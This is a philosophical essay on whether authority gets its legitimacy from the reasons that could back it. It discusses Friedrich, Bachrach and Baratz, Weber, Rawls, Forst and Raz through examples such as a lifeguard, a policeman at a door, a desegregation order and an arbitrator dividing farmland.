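# Whether giving reasons makes authority legitimate, and how justification differs from persuasion

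## Friedrich's claim that authority rests on reasons that could be given

Authority, in the ordinary sense, is the standing to tell other people what to do or believe and have them go along without force and without working the matter out for themselves. Parents, judges, doctors, referees and governments all claim some of it. To explain what could give one person this standing over another, philosophers have pointed to the consent of those who obey, or to the benefits of public order. Carl Joachim Friedrich (1901–1984), a German-born political scientist who taught at Harvard from 1926, held instead that a command or statement has authority when its speaker could back it with reasons, whether or not the speaker ever does. He called this backing "reasoned elaboration". His claim ties authority to justification, but someone who offers reasons may be justifying a demand or may only be talking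 people into it.

When a lifeguard blows a whistle and waves swimmers out of the sea, most come out at once, though nobody asks for a reason and he gives none. They might suppose that he has seen a current, think it is enough that the town gave him the job, or fear a ban from the beach. Friedrich would explain why it is right to obey the lifeguard by starting from the idea that he has a reason for the order. He would say that fear of a ban has nothing to do with authority.

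### How the account works

Friedrich set out the account in a 1958 essay, "Authority, Reason, and Discretion". The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) adopted it for the study of local politics in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, where they quote his definition of authority as "a quality of communication" that possesses "the potentiality of reasoned elaboration". On this definition, authority belongs to the lifeguard's whistle, as a communication, rather than to his red shirt or to the lifeguard himself. Swimmers can ignore him if he starts telling them how to vote. Bachrach and Baratz conclude that nobody possesses authority as they would an object. It exists between people, when a listener regards what a speaker says as authoritative.

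Friedrich's wording varied. In *Freedom versus Authority* (1972) he described authority as "the capacity for reasoned elaboration", which makes it a quality of a person rather than of what the person says. Under this definition, an official who can usually defend his decisions still has authority when he makes one he can't defend. If authority is instead a quality of what he says, that decision has none, however good his record.

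On Bachrach and Baratz's reading, the reasons can stay unspoken as long as they could be given and the listener recognises this. This makes the theory plausible for surgeons and ships' officers, who cannot stop to argue. It also combines two conditions, that there are reasons and that the listener thinks there are. When the listener is wrong to think so, Friedrich called the authority "false".

In *Apuntes sobre el valor de la discreción*, a short note in Spanish on the value of discretion, Friedrich (1958) discusses a board with a post to fill. Several candidates have the required age, schooling and experience, so the rules no longer decide between them and somebody has to choose. Whoever delegated the choice expects the chooser to be able to account for it later. "My intuition told me that he was the best candidate" is seldom an acceptable reason, and "I liked his face" is worse. An acceptable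 reason would be that the office already has plenty of Harvard graduates and could use some variety, or that its Yale graduates have worked out so well that it should take another.

Such reasoning concerns ends as well as means. In Friedrich's example, a personnel officer may cite a candidate's languages, which bear on the work, but may also mention that the successful candidate is a firm believer in democracy and a good family man, or that the other one seems to believe in socialism, or is a bachelor and a drunkard. Friedrich concludes that discretion depends on the organisation's prevailing values and beliefs as well as on its tasks. Many people would now say that being a bachelor is no reason against hiring someone, though in an office of 1958 it could pass for one. The dated example shows that what counts as reasoned elaboration varies with what the people around the speaker value, and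 nothing in it ensures that they value the right things.

The same dependence shows when authority fails. In *Man and His Government* (1963), Friedrich considers Gandhi's noncooperation and the passive resistance of Germans to the French in the Ruhr in 1923. He argues that such resistance undermines a regime's authority and legitimacy by "dramatizing the divisions in the underlying system of values and beliefs". Without having to win an argument, the resisters make it plain that rulers and ruled lack the common values that an argument would have to appeal to.

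From all this Friedrich inferred that authority is not a form of power. Bachrach and Baratz sharpen the contrast by defining power as requiring a conflict of values or aims between two parties, in which one gives way for fear of losing something he values more. In their example, an armed sentry threatens to shoot a man in uniform unless he halts, and the man halts. An onlooker could not tell whether the sentry exercised power, because that depends on why the man halted. If he halted from fear, the sentry did exercise power. But the man may be a trained soldier who thinks that soldiers ought to obey sentries. He would then have halted for an unarmed sentry too, so the sentry exercised no power over him.

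In the note on discretion, Friedrich claimed more boldly that, among reasonable people, what reasoning can demonstrate needs no coercion. But the note's English abstract grants that discretion presupposes room for reasonable people to disagree. The argument for another Yale graduate makes the choice defensible without demonstrating that it is right, and a disappointed candidate could follow every step and still think that the board chose wrongly. If authority requires only that decisions be defensible, some reasonable people will disagree with authoritative decisions, and the official will need either coercion or some further reason why they ought to comply.

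### Weber, and authority as formal power

Friedrich was arguing against people who treated authority as a special kind of power. Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan had defined it as "formal power", and the sociologist Robert Bierstedt as "institutionalized power". Bachrach and Baratz answer such definitions with a fictional case in which mutineers on the USS *Caine* depose their captain, Queeg. He still holds his formal position, but nobody obeys him. Bachrach and Baratz think that saying he still has authority only creates confusion.

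One could easily reply that Queeg kept his right to command but lost his crew's obedience, and that both facts need a name.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes legitimate authority from de facto authority. Legitimate authority is a right to direct others that gives them a reason, usually a duty, to comply. A person has de facto authority if people generally obey him because they believe he has that right, whether or not they are correct. If we assume that a lifeguard properly appointed by the town has legitimate authority, he has it even when drunken swimmers ignore him. A prankster who puts on a lifeguard's red shirt and clears the water has de facto authority until somebody recognises him.

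Friedrich's larger opponent was the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished three sources of legitimacy. People accept a ruler because things have always been done that way (traditional), because the ruler holds office under valid rules (rational-legal), or because the ruler has extraordinary personal gifts (charismatic). *Freedom and Authority* points out that each of these rests on belief, whether in custom or in a truth that majorities can reveal. What Weber called legitimate is therefore close to what philosophers now call de facto authority, a difference in usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns readers about. In *Authority and Legitimacy* (1972), Friedrich complained that Weber "failed to distinguish clearly authority from legitimacy". For Friedrich, legitimacy concerns Rousseau's question of what could make it rightful that people live under government, while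 authority concerns the reasons behind what a ruler says. Those reasons may be missing even when everyone believes they exist.

It is doubtful that Friedrich got away from Weber. *Authority and Community* (1977), a study of Friedrich and two other theorists, notes that on his view an ideology can legitimise rule, so Hitler and Stalin could have exercised legitimate rule as well as authority. Yet Turner (2023), in *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"*, quotes him as writing that "in a totalitarian society true authority is altogether destroyed". These claims are hard to reconcile. If a community's shared values settle what counts as a reason, then leaders of a community with murderous values can give reasons for murderous orders, and those orders will have authority. If "true" authority needs reasons that are actually good, Friedrich needs a standard from outside the community. *Authority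 and Community* tries to supply one by arguing that authority must have roots in "transcendent standards" as well as in shared beliefs and traditions.

### Official discretion and its critics

Friedrich used the theory to defend the discretion of officials. In his note, discretion begins where no rule has been made or none could be, but the official still may not act on a whim. His examples include Eisenhower's decision to cross the Channel and Truman's to intervene in Korea. Plato would have left such decisions to philosopher-kings with unlimited discretion. Friedrich thinks this position is hard to refute if there is a reliable way to choose the kings, but he does not accept that there is. He would instead rely on trained officials who know their field and can give a reasoned account of their work.

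Others at Harvard were thinking along similar lines. Friedrich thanks a discussion group, mostly law professors, that met in 1956–57 on the initiative of the legal philosopher Lon Fuller to talk about rules and discretion. In November 1956 H. L. A. Hart, a visitor at the law school, wrote an essay that placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of fixed rules; *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* analyses it. In 1958 the teaching materials of Henry Hart and Albert Sacks used the same phrase, "reasoned elaboration", for how judges make law. Kennedy, in *A Critique of the Hart & Sacks Legal Process Materials*, presents this as their solution to an apparent anomaly in a democracy, that unelected judges with long terms make law. Friedrich's officials are in much the same position, because they are also unelected and their ability to give reasons has to make up for it.

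His critics did not think it could. Herbert Finer, whose objections Turner recounts, wanted elected representatives to determine what officials do "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible". Joseph Dorfman, reviewing Friedrich's wartime book on the common man, saw an all-powerful civil service behind its talk of mutual service. Turner argues that Friedrich replaced accountability to voters with the "responsibility" of bureaucrats to their peers and superiors. Friedrich reasoned that the people have no specific will about technicalities such as revenue collection and only want officials to do the job well, but Turner wonders how the people would know whether it had been done well.

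The charge has some history behind it. In the early 1930s Friedrich defended President Hindenburg's use of Article 48, the emergency clause of the Weimar constitution, and assured his readers that the crisis did not imply a dictatorship. In 1937 he admitted that "the doings of the National Socialists make me look like a fool", though he still expected to be right in the long run. Although Turner writes as an opponent, he also records that Friedrich campaigned against the Nazis and helped German émigrés to resettle. Friedrich's misjudgement about Weimar does not refute his 1958 theory of authority.

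Still, the critics point to a real problem in the theory itself. In the hiring example, the superior who delegated the choice may ask for reasons, but the rejected candidate is given none. If reasons need only be available, and only colleagues and superiors ever ask for them, an official could go a whole career without giving any to the people his decisions affect. The text of Friedrich's note requires only that the official be able to give a reasoned elaboration, though in the English abstract he "must give" one. The note also praises "cooperative administration", in which an official who introduces new farming methods has to win the help of the farmers, who can make or break the policy. He might do that by justifying the policy to them, or by persuading them in some other way.

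### Explanation, justification and persuasion

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about. A justification is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, or the act of offering one. "I liked his face" may be a true explanation of the board's choice, but it does nothing to justify it. Persuasion is causing someone to believe or do something by communication, whatever the merits of what one says. Suppose the lifeguard sees a dangerous current but shouts "Shark!" because he expects the swimmers to laugh at a warning about the current. He persuades them to get out without justifying the order to them, although he knows a justification for it.

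Reasons can be normative or motivating. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an act or a belief, and a motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acted. Suppose the current is running again, but this time the lifeguard has not noticed it and clears the water because he wants to go home early. The current is a normative reason for his order, but his motivating reason is the wish to go home. Someone who knew about the current could back the order with good reasons, but the lifeguard, as things stand, could not. Friedrich's definition does not settle whether the reasons must be the speaker's own, or even whether the speaker must know of them.

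The lifeguard can also speak with two kinds of authority. "Get out of the water" exercises practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. "There is a current by the pier" exercises theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. Friedrich's formula covers both, but it suits theoretical authority better, since a doctor with no grounds for a diagnosis has no authority on the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of practical authority is a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. No argument favours 55 over 54, yet once the legislature has fixed the number, drivers have a duty to keep to it. Most theorists hold that the duty to follow a legitimate authority's directives comes from who issued them, whatever their content. In Robert Paul Wolff's words, to obey someone is to do what he tells you "because he tells you to do it". Hannah Arendt and Joseph Raz each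 built an account of authority that leaves less room for argument than Friedrich's. Friedrich could answer that there are reasons for letting the legislature choose a number, even if there are none for the number it chose. But those reasons support the office, and the authority no longer depends on the quality of the particular communication.

### What reasons might do for authority

Whether giving reasons makes authority legitimate is several questions, one of which is whether reasons create authority. If they do, a lifeguard has the right to clear the water because there is a good case for clearing it. But this doesn't explain why the right belongs to the lifeguard in particular, since anyone could make the same case. A holidaymaker who is an oceanographer may understand the current far better than the lifeguard does, and the swimmers would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right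 to order them out.

Perhaps, then, reasons are only evidence of authority. The lifeguard's authority would come from something else, such as his appointment or the consent of the people on the beach, and his ability to explain himself would be evidence that he is competent and holds the post. That evidence can mislead, because the prankster in the red shirt may also have read about currents.

Or reasons may only make authority acceptable. Swimmers who understand why they had to get out will complain less and listen sooner next time. The reasons only have to convince them, so a false story about a shark works as well as the truth about the current. Justification then no longer differs from persuasion, and authority is again a matter of what people believe, as Weber thought.

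A single paragraph of Friedrich's note on discretion supports all of these readings. He writes that only communication that effective reasoning could sustain has real authority, which makes reasons the source of authority. He adds that a person who can defend his acts in this way shows himself fit for discretionary office, which makes reasons evidence of fitness. He also says that discretion exercised this way loses its coercive overtones among reasonable people, which is a claim about how people receive the decisions that affect them.

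## The policeman at the door and the desegregation order: reasonable by whose values?

Friedrich left it unclear whose values decide what counts as a reason. Bachrach and Baratz, who adopted his definition, give the simplest answer, which is that a command has authority for a listener if she recognises that it is reasonable by her own values. They apply this to a policeman's demand and a court's order, and in both cases they meet problems that they partly admit.

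### A demand with nothing behind it

A policeman demands to enter a house. The householder lets him in without asking why, because she assumes he could give a good reason. She then discovers that he has none. Bachrach and Baratz say that if she still obeys him, she is now responding to his power. On their view, his badge, uniform and gun never gave him authority, because his authority depended on whether he could defend the demand.

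The policeman on the doorstep had false authority. The householder believed there were good reasons for his demand, but there were none. If he had really been chasing a burglar over her garden wall, she would have believed the same thing and opened the door just as quickly, so her belief that he has reasons can't be what gives him reasons. Asking for an explanation might not have helped her, because he could have invented a burglar, and a fluent lie might well have satisfied her more than a muddled true account.

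The householder can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the burglar is real, but she has had trouble with the police before and thinks the policeman is lying. She does not accept his reasons, so on Bachrach and Baratz's account he has no authority over her. Someone who thinks legitimate authority is a right would say he had it all along and she failed to see it.

A listener can therefore be wrong about whether there are reasons behind a demand, but on this account she cannot be wrong about what would make a good reason, because her own values determine that. A householder who thinks the police may go wherever they please would accept almost anything the policeman said, and his authority over her would be genuine.

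### One order and several ways of obeying it

The second example is an imaginary Southern town whose white citizens have decided to obey a federal court's desegregation order. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and many white Southerners, including some lawyers, denied that federal courts had the authority to order school districts to integrate. Bachrach and Baratz sort the town's white citizens by their motives for obeying.

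| Group | Why they act as they do | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and businessmen | They fear contempt proceedings, or a boycott and racial strife that would cut profits | Power |
| Moderates, first group | They find the substance of the ruling reasonable | Authority |
| Moderates, second group | They reject the substance but accept the judicial process as legitimate and reasonable | Authority |
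| "Other-directed" people | They reject the ruling on both counts but worry about their standing in the community | Influence |
| The mass | They conform with little or no awareness of the issue | Manipulation |
| A defiant official | He refuses to comply and goes to jail | Force |

They also mention extreme segregationists whom the court cannot reach, and whose behaviour they leave unanalysed.

Both groups of moderates count as responding to authority, because each can see a reasoned case for complying. But the second group disagrees with the court about what should happen in the schools. They find it reasonable to have courts whose rulings people follow even when they dislike them. Similarly, the householder could hate having her house searched and still believe that people should let in a policeman who has a warrant. Whether a lawful demand has authority for her will then depend on how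 much she values legal procedure.

"Other-directed" people, in the sociologist David Riesman's term, are here those who follow the lead of the people they most respect. Bachrach and Baratz say that such people are under influence rather than power, since nobody threatens them. But worry about one's standing in the community is close to fear of a penalty, and they admit that the line between influence and power is hard to draw. Their example is an ambitious young man who always obeys his rich uncle. He may not know whether he does so because he admires wealth or because he wants the inheritance.

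Their label of manipulation fits the mass badly. They define manipulation as disguising a demand and its source, so that the other person does not realise that anyone is asking anything of him. Nobody in the town need have done this, since the court issued its order openly and these people simply went along with everyone else. Forst's *Noumenal Power* (2015) describes them better. It reserves "power" for cases in which one person intentionally moves another by giving him a reason. When women keep to patriarchal rules although the patriarch is absent or no longer tries to dominate, Forst speaks of influence, because nobody is exercising power over them at that moment. The town's mass may have gone along with desegregation in this way, and perhaps with segregation before that.

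The judge's motives need not match those of the people who obey him. He might rely on the threat of jail while a moderate complies because she agrees with the ruling. Bachrach and Baratz call this a hybrid case, in which someone sought to exercise power but exercised authority instead. They argue that political scientists can apply such categories without reading minds, because they can infer intent from behaviour, as courts do.

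That is a fair defence of the table as a classification of motives, but the moderates' reasons for complying don't show whether they were right to comply. Convinced segregationists obeying a segregation order would belong in the same row. The table also leaves out the town's black residents, whose lives segregation had governed too. One could ask whether segregation laws ever had authority over them.

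### Actual values and correct ones

Bachrach and Baratz return to the policeman and suppose that the law allows him to enter and he explains this correctly, but his explanation makes no sense in terms of the householder's own values. They say that he then has no authority as far as she is concerned, though he still has it as far as society and its courts are concerned, provided that they consider the law authoritative.

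For the courts, authority "both justifies and limits the use of power". The policeman may push past the householder when the courts accept his reasons, but he may not do so whenever he likes, since they do not accept every reason. This limit depends on the courts' values, which the householder may not share. Bachrach and Baratz concede that it is "small comfort" to believers in democracy unless the reasoning is meaningful to a majority of the people. In a segregated town, most white voters may have found the case for segregation meaningful. A majority of the whole country might have disagreed, but the definition does not specify which majority to count.

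Bachrach and Baratz also see a danger in their own account. In a healthy society, officials who have to justify themselves by its values will keep to legitimate acts. Where a society's values are "pathological", authority can become "a tool in furthering the state of pathology". A generation before the court's order, for example, a school official might turn away a black child and explain to the white neighbours why the races need separate schools. He is giving a reasoned elaboration of his decision, and all of it fits what they already believe. The better he does this, the more secure segregation becomes, because the neighbours now have arguments for what may have been only a habit. Calling their values pathological requires an outside standard, which Friedrich's theory also needed and which Bachrach and Baratz do not supply.

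Bachrach and Baratz's remark on brainwashing makes the problem worse. Authority turned into power when the householder found out about the policeman, and they observe that power can also turn into authority. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Big Brother's regime works on prisoners who at first obey from fear, until they love him and sincerely find the commands reasonable. This isn't false authority, because the commands can now be justified by reasons that fit the prisoners' values, even though the regime instilled those values. Bachrach and Baratz call the case "gruesome" but still count it as authority. They compare it to a child who at first obeys because a parent threatens a spanking and later accepts the rules of the house.

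One might reply that values should count only if people acquired them in the right way. That would require distinguishing Big Brother's influence from a parent's, which theories of manipulation try to do. The distinction is hard to draw because most adults got many of their values from parents, schools and churches that never asked their permission. White children in the town presumably learned about segregation in much the same way as they learned good manners.

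This leaves Friedrich's theory with a dilemma. If reasons have to fit the values that listeners actually have, then anyone who can shape those values can create authority. If reasons have to fit correct values instead, Big Brother has no authority however much his subjects love him, and the segregationists' objections don't weaken the court's authority. But then a rightful search has authority over the householder whether or not she recognises the policeman's reasons. This version gives up what made Friedrich's theory distinctive, which was that it located authority in what passes between a speaker and a listener.

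The same difficulty arises in recent work on the authority of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which one state annexes another's territory against the inhabitants' will and then governs them justly. Many people feel that the annexing state still has no right to rule. Anna Stilz explains this by arguing that political institutions must in some way reflect the judgments and priorities of those who live under them. To avoid giving unjust people a veto, she adds that a state may override dissenters who reject basic justice "without any moral loss". The encyclopedia raises the concern that her view may then be no different from the one she opposes, because if people can reasonably withhold their support only when the case for the institutions is poor, legitimacy depends only on the quality of that case.

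### Reasons that reasonable people could accept

The main attempt to escape the dilemma is public justification, the idea that a rule must be justifiable to everyone it claims authority over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this idea between consent and truth. People need not have actually agreed to the rule, but it is not enough for the rule to be correct. It must be one they could accept if they were somewhat better than they are, for instance if they reasoned without obvious mistakes and were willing to deal fairly with others.

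Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, asks what reasons citizens can give one another when they will never agree about religion or morality. His criterion of reciprocity requires anyone who proposes terms of cooperation to believe that others could reasonably agree to them "as free and equal citizens, and not as dominated or manipulated". From this he concludes that people exercise political power legitimately only when they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for doing so are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons too. Like Friedrich, Rawls is concerned with reasons that someone would offer if called upon, but he is much stricter about who must be able to accept them.

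Rawls illustrates the criterion with Michael Servetus, a sixteenth-century theologian whom the authorities in Geneva burned as a heretic. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could reasonably expect him, as a free and equal citizen, to accept Calvin's reasons. Black parents in the Southern town were in a similar position with the school official. They could understand his speech, but if they were his equals, he could not reasonably expect them to agree. Rawls thinks that denying people basic liberties will normally fail the criterion for this reason.

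The criterion also deals with brainwashing. Big Brother's prisoner accepts the regime's commands as someone it has dominated and manipulated, so his acceptance does not make them legitimate. The criterion handles the second group of moderates well too, since Rawls holds that when officials and citizens follow public reason, the resulting law binds even those who think another law would have been more reasonable. Rawls limits public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so it would apply to the constitutional rules on when the police may enter a home, but hardly to every police visit.

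*The Justification of Basic Rights* (Forst, 2017) starts from a moral right to justification. Everyone subject to a set of norms has this right, including people who cannot argue for themselves, and nobody can forfeit it, even by committing a terrible crime. Basic norms must satisfy two conditions, reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity means that no one may make demands that he denies to others, or impose on them values and interests that cannot be generalised. Generality means that everyone to whom the norms are meant to apply must be equally involved in justifying them. White parents who insist on choosing their children's school but deny black parents that choice violate reciprocity, and a school board that settles the matter without hearing from the black parents violates generality.

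Forst's second condition gives actual listeners a larger role than Rawls's test of legitimacy does. Under Rawls's test, the person exercising power judges what others might accept. A legislator could decide, without speaking to any householders, that they could reasonably accept a new search law. Rawls also holds that officials have a moral duty to explain their positions to other citizens, but Forst goes further. He wants both our best judgment of what people could accept and procedures in which they take part, as equals, in settling the norms they live under. Citizens can then find fault with a justification that seemed acceptable to the legislator.

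In *Noumenal Power*, Forst distinguishes between justifications that people accept and those that are acceptable. In his sense, pointing a gun at someone "gives" her a reason, because she may see the threat as good enough grounds to comply. He describes exercising power as influencing other people's "space of reasons", or even sealing it off. A justification is ideological when it defends subordination with bad reasons that free and equal people could not share if they discussed them without that subordination. This test avoids having to trace where everyone's values came from, which was the difficulty with Big Brother and the parent. It separates the two cases because a child can grow up, argue about the rules of the house and perhaps keep most of them, while Big Brother cannot allow such an argument.

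### What "reasonable" takes for granted

These repairs depend heavily on what "reasonable" means. Rawls's reasonable person already regards other citizens as free and equal and is prepared to offer them fair terms. He also accepts what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment, the difficulties in assessing evidence and weighing values that lead intelligent people to different conclusions. A committed segregationist fails the first condition, so his rejection of the court's order doesn't count against it. But he denies that black and white citizens are equals, so telling him that everyone who believes in their equality could accept the order gives him no reason to change his mind.

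The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as how far to idealise people. If we improve them only slightly, some will still have grounds to reject even a ban on racial discrimination. If we improve them a great deal, it is hard to say how we have justified the rule to the people who actually live under it. We might as well say that the rule is right and its opponents are mistaken. Joseph Raz suspected in 1990 that there may be no middle way between actual agreement and rational justification. If he was right, deciding whom to count as reasonable still requires choosing between people's actual values and the correct ones.

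Gerald Gaus nonetheless looked for a middle way. He imagines each person as she would be after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from her own commitments. This imagined person is much closer to the real householder. But a segregationist might reason this well for years and remain a segregationist. Critics also doubt that people with such varied commitments would agree on any rules.

David Estlund's objection concerns the principle of public justification itself. The principle that moral principles are valid only if a man called Albert endorses them passes its own test if Albert endorses it, but it is still absurd. Likewise, the fact that all reasonable people accept public justification doesn't support it if accepting it is part of what we mean by "reasonable".

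Forst's critics raise similar problems. In *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons* (2020), Besch argues that Forst builds reciprocity on an idea of the reasonable that makes his test "viciously regressive". A regress could start because we need a standard of reasonableness to decide whether anyone can reasonably reject a norm. If that standard must also be one that nobody can reasonably reject, we have to ask the same question again. A review of Forst's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of who counts as a moral person. We would have to answer this before we could check whether a norm is justifiable to all moral persons, so the principle that picked them out would be more basic than Forst's. The question has practical consequences in the Southern town, where the school official might have carefully justified himself to everyone he considered his equal but not to anyone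 else.

Forst replies that the principle of justification is its own ground. As Besch reports his argument, anyone who claims that a moral or political view is right thereby commits himself to reciprocity and generality. When the official tells black parents that separate schools are right and that they ought to comply, he is making a claim on them, so he owes an answer to them as well as to his neighbours. He could avoid that obligation by dropping the claim and relying on the sheriff, but he would then be exercising power without authority.

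This is a good reply to anyone who claims authority and refuses to answer for it, but it less clearly establishes equality. A slaveholder may sincerely believe that his orders are right and that he owes reasons for them only to other slaveholders. His view is monstrous, but he does not seem to contradict himself. Forst might not be surprised, since he says that we can get only as much normativity out of a procedure as we put into it, and equal standing is one of the things he puts in.

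Rawls is more open about it. He writes that political liberalism "does not engage" people who reject constitutional democracy and its criterion of reciprocity. He works out what citizens owe one another once they regard each other as free and equal, but he does not try to prove that they are. Some defenders of public reason add that "unreasonable" is a technical term, which need not affect anybody's rights. The segregationist can keep his vote, his freedom of speech and his protection against policemen entering his home without grounds.

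The reply is honest, but it means that we cannot work out which values are good just by asking what people could accept, without further moral premises. Someone has to defend the equality of citizens as correct, and that defense does not depend on whether the segregationist agrees.

Even once people's equality is established, what they can accept still matters. Suppose that Calvin was right about the Trinity, which Servetus denied. If only correct values mattered, Calvin would have had some reason to silence him. Under the criterion of reciprocity, Calvin could not use that reason, because he could not expect Servetus to accept it as a free and equal citizen. A policeman who came for Servetus's books would have had no authority over him, even if Calvin's doctrine was true. The criterion helps less when a reasonable householder has heard a decent case for the search and still thinks it is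 a mistake.

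## The arbitrator whose ruling binds without convincing

The unconvinced householder is in much the same position as someone who has lost an arbitration. Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), a blog, gives the example of two farmers who want to divide a plot of land they own jointly. They agree that the division should be fair but not on which principle of fairness should decide it, so they submit the dispute to an arbitrator. Suppose one farmer paid for most of the land and the other has done most of the work on it. The arbitrator gives the field with the stream to the man who did the work, and the dry field to the woman who paid. She thinks the ruling gives far too little weight to her money, but she also thinks she has to accept it.

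The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how she could be right on both counts. In *The Problem of Authority*, he says the problem is how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He called his answer the service conception because, on his view, an authority's job is to serve the people it directs. He admitted that it relies on very few ideas and that many people found it implausible, though Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) calls it the most influential theory of legitimate authority.

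### What the arbitrator does for the farmers

The farmers already had reasons to divide the land one way or another, such as the woman's money and the man's work, when they asked the arbitrator to weigh them. If the arbitrator awards the stream to the man because he hopes to buy that field from him next year, he has not done what they asked, even if the award happens to be fair. Raz generalises this as the dependence thesis, which requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz lets an authority also consider other things, such as its own administrative needs, as long as it acts primarily for its subjects' reasons.

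The ruling then has to replace those reasons. If the woman and the man each treated it as one more consideration to weigh along with the money and the work, they would probably end up where they started and need another arbitrator. Raz therefore holds that an authority's directive is a pre-emptive reason, which takes the place of some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. The ruling gives the woman a reason to give up the field with the stream, and also what Raz calls an "exclusionary" reason not to act on the considerations the arbitrator has already weighed. Placani reports that Raz compares this with the legal doctrine of *res judicata*, under which the parties to a case cannot bring it again once a court has decided it.

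A directive excludes only some reasons. An excluded reason cannot defeat the directive, however weighty it is, but any other reason still counts, even a trifling one. The arbitrator has dealt with the money, so the woman may not hold on to the field because of it, however much she paid. But nobody asked him about the gas main under the new boundary, and she should consider that before she digs holes for the fence. She may also keep thinking about the money. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) points out that Raz lets people deliberate about excluded reasons as much as they like, provided they do not act on them. She can therefore tell everyone in the village that the ruling was wrong, as long as she puts up the fence.

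This works only if the farmers can tell what the ruling requires without going back to the original dispute. If the arbitrator had told them to divide the land fairly, they would know no more than before. Philosophical Disquisitions uses the farmers to argue that an authority cannot mediate between people and their reasons if it only sends them back to those reasons.

But why should the arbitrator have any authority over the farmers in the first place? According to Raz's normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

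The arbitrator could meet this condition by being a better judge than either farmer, since he has no stake in the land and has divided many farms. He could also meet it without being a better judge, if several divisions are fair enough and the farmers will miss the spring sowing if they keep arguing. Each farmer then does better by following almost anyone the other will also follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Raz as saying that the ability to secure coordination is a major factor, if not the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities. Rosen (2014), in *Two Logics of Authority*, draws a related distinction between "epistemic" and "decisionist" authority, and holds that they can affect people's practical reasoning differently. An arbitrator's explanation might show the farmers how well he judges, but it adds little when his decision is useful mainly because it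 lets them coordinate.

Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that acting on the right reasons matter more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose on his own. Even so, it would be better for Alf to choose his own friends. Placani's example meets the condition. The board of a yacht club bans inflatable slides from the marina, and a member who has no interest in slides gives up nothing important by leaving the matter to the board.

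An arbitrator who meets these conditions has authority over the boundary but not over what the farmers grow. He keeps that authority even when he rules wrongly. The loser usually believes the ruling is mistaken, so if the woman could ignore any ruling she believed to be mistaken, the farmers would have no use for an arbitrator. Raz disagrees here with Friedrich's claim that a command gets its authority from the reasons that could back it. A good arbitrator's bad ruling may have no adequate defence, but the farmers still have to follow it because they do better on the whole by obeying him.

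Some critics reply that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz's main answer is that people should watch for clear cases in which a directive ought to give way, and not reconsider the rest. Awarding 52 acres of a 50-acre plot would be a clear case, because anyone can add up the acres without thinking about fairness. Giving the man the wrong field may be a much more serious mistake, but the farmers could establish that it was the wrong field only by arbitrating the dispute again.

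### Command, counsel and argument

Thomas Hobbes had already distinguished having to obey from having a reason to agree. In *Leviathan* (1651), he writes that a person commands when he tells someone to do something and expects his will to be reason enough, and counsels when he argues from the benefit to the listener. People can be obliged to obey a command but not to take advice, because the harm of ignoring advice falls on the person who ignores it. Hobbes adds that advice becomes a command if the person has promised to follow it, which is roughly what happens to the arbitrator's opinion when the farmers agree to submit to it.

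Hobbes also thought that people command for their own benefit and counsel for the benefit of others. Raz's arbitrator fits neither description. The woman has to follow his ruling because he made it, as with a command, but he has to decide by reasons that apply to her and her neighbour, as a good counsellor would.

Hannah Arendt allowed less room for argument than either of them. Part of her essay on authority first appeared in 1958 in a volume that Friedrich edited, and it contradicts him almost directly. In *Between Past and Future*, Arendt (1961) holds that authority is incompatible with persuasion, because persuasion works by argument and presupposes that people are equals: "Where arguments are used, authority is left in abeyance." Authority also excludes force, since a ruler who has to use force has already lost his authority. It rests on a hierarchy that both the one who commands and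 the one who obeys recognise as right, and in which each has a settled place. Parents and teachers supplied the model. Arendt thought that authority of this kind had vanished from the modern world.

Arendt is right that an arbitrator would have no authority if each ruling had to wait until the loser agreed with it. But arbitrators often write out their reasons, and the losers still have to comply even if they find those reasons weak. Giving arguments suspends authority only when compliance depends on whether they convince. It is also hard to say what authority the arbitrator has on Arendt's account. She denies that authority can rest on common reason, and the farmers have no settled place beneath him, since they put him above them only for an afternoon, to settle a dispute over one plot of land. Raz can say that the arbitrator has authority because the farmers do better by following him.

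### A hundred questions

An arbitrator can explain a ruling without losing his authority, but the explanation may tempt the loser to judge the case again for herself. Some arithmetic shows the harm this can do.

A farmer has to answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about her land, such as whether a field needs draining. On her own, she gets 70 of them right. An adviser gets 90 right, and his errors are independent of hers. They are both right on 63 questions (0.7 × 0.9 × 100) and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34. The adviser is right on 27 of those, and she is right on 7.

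If she always takes his answer, she gets 90 right. Suppose instead that she thinks again whenever they disagree and overrules him in 10 of the 34 cases, chosen no better than chance. She can expect to be right in about two of them and wrong in about eight, so her score drops to about 84. In general, if she corrects *c* of his mistakes and rejects *r* of his correct answers, her score is 90 + *c* − *r*. The disagreements contain 27 of his correct answers and only 7 of his mistakes, so to break even she must be nearly four times as likely to overrule him when he is wrong as when he is right.

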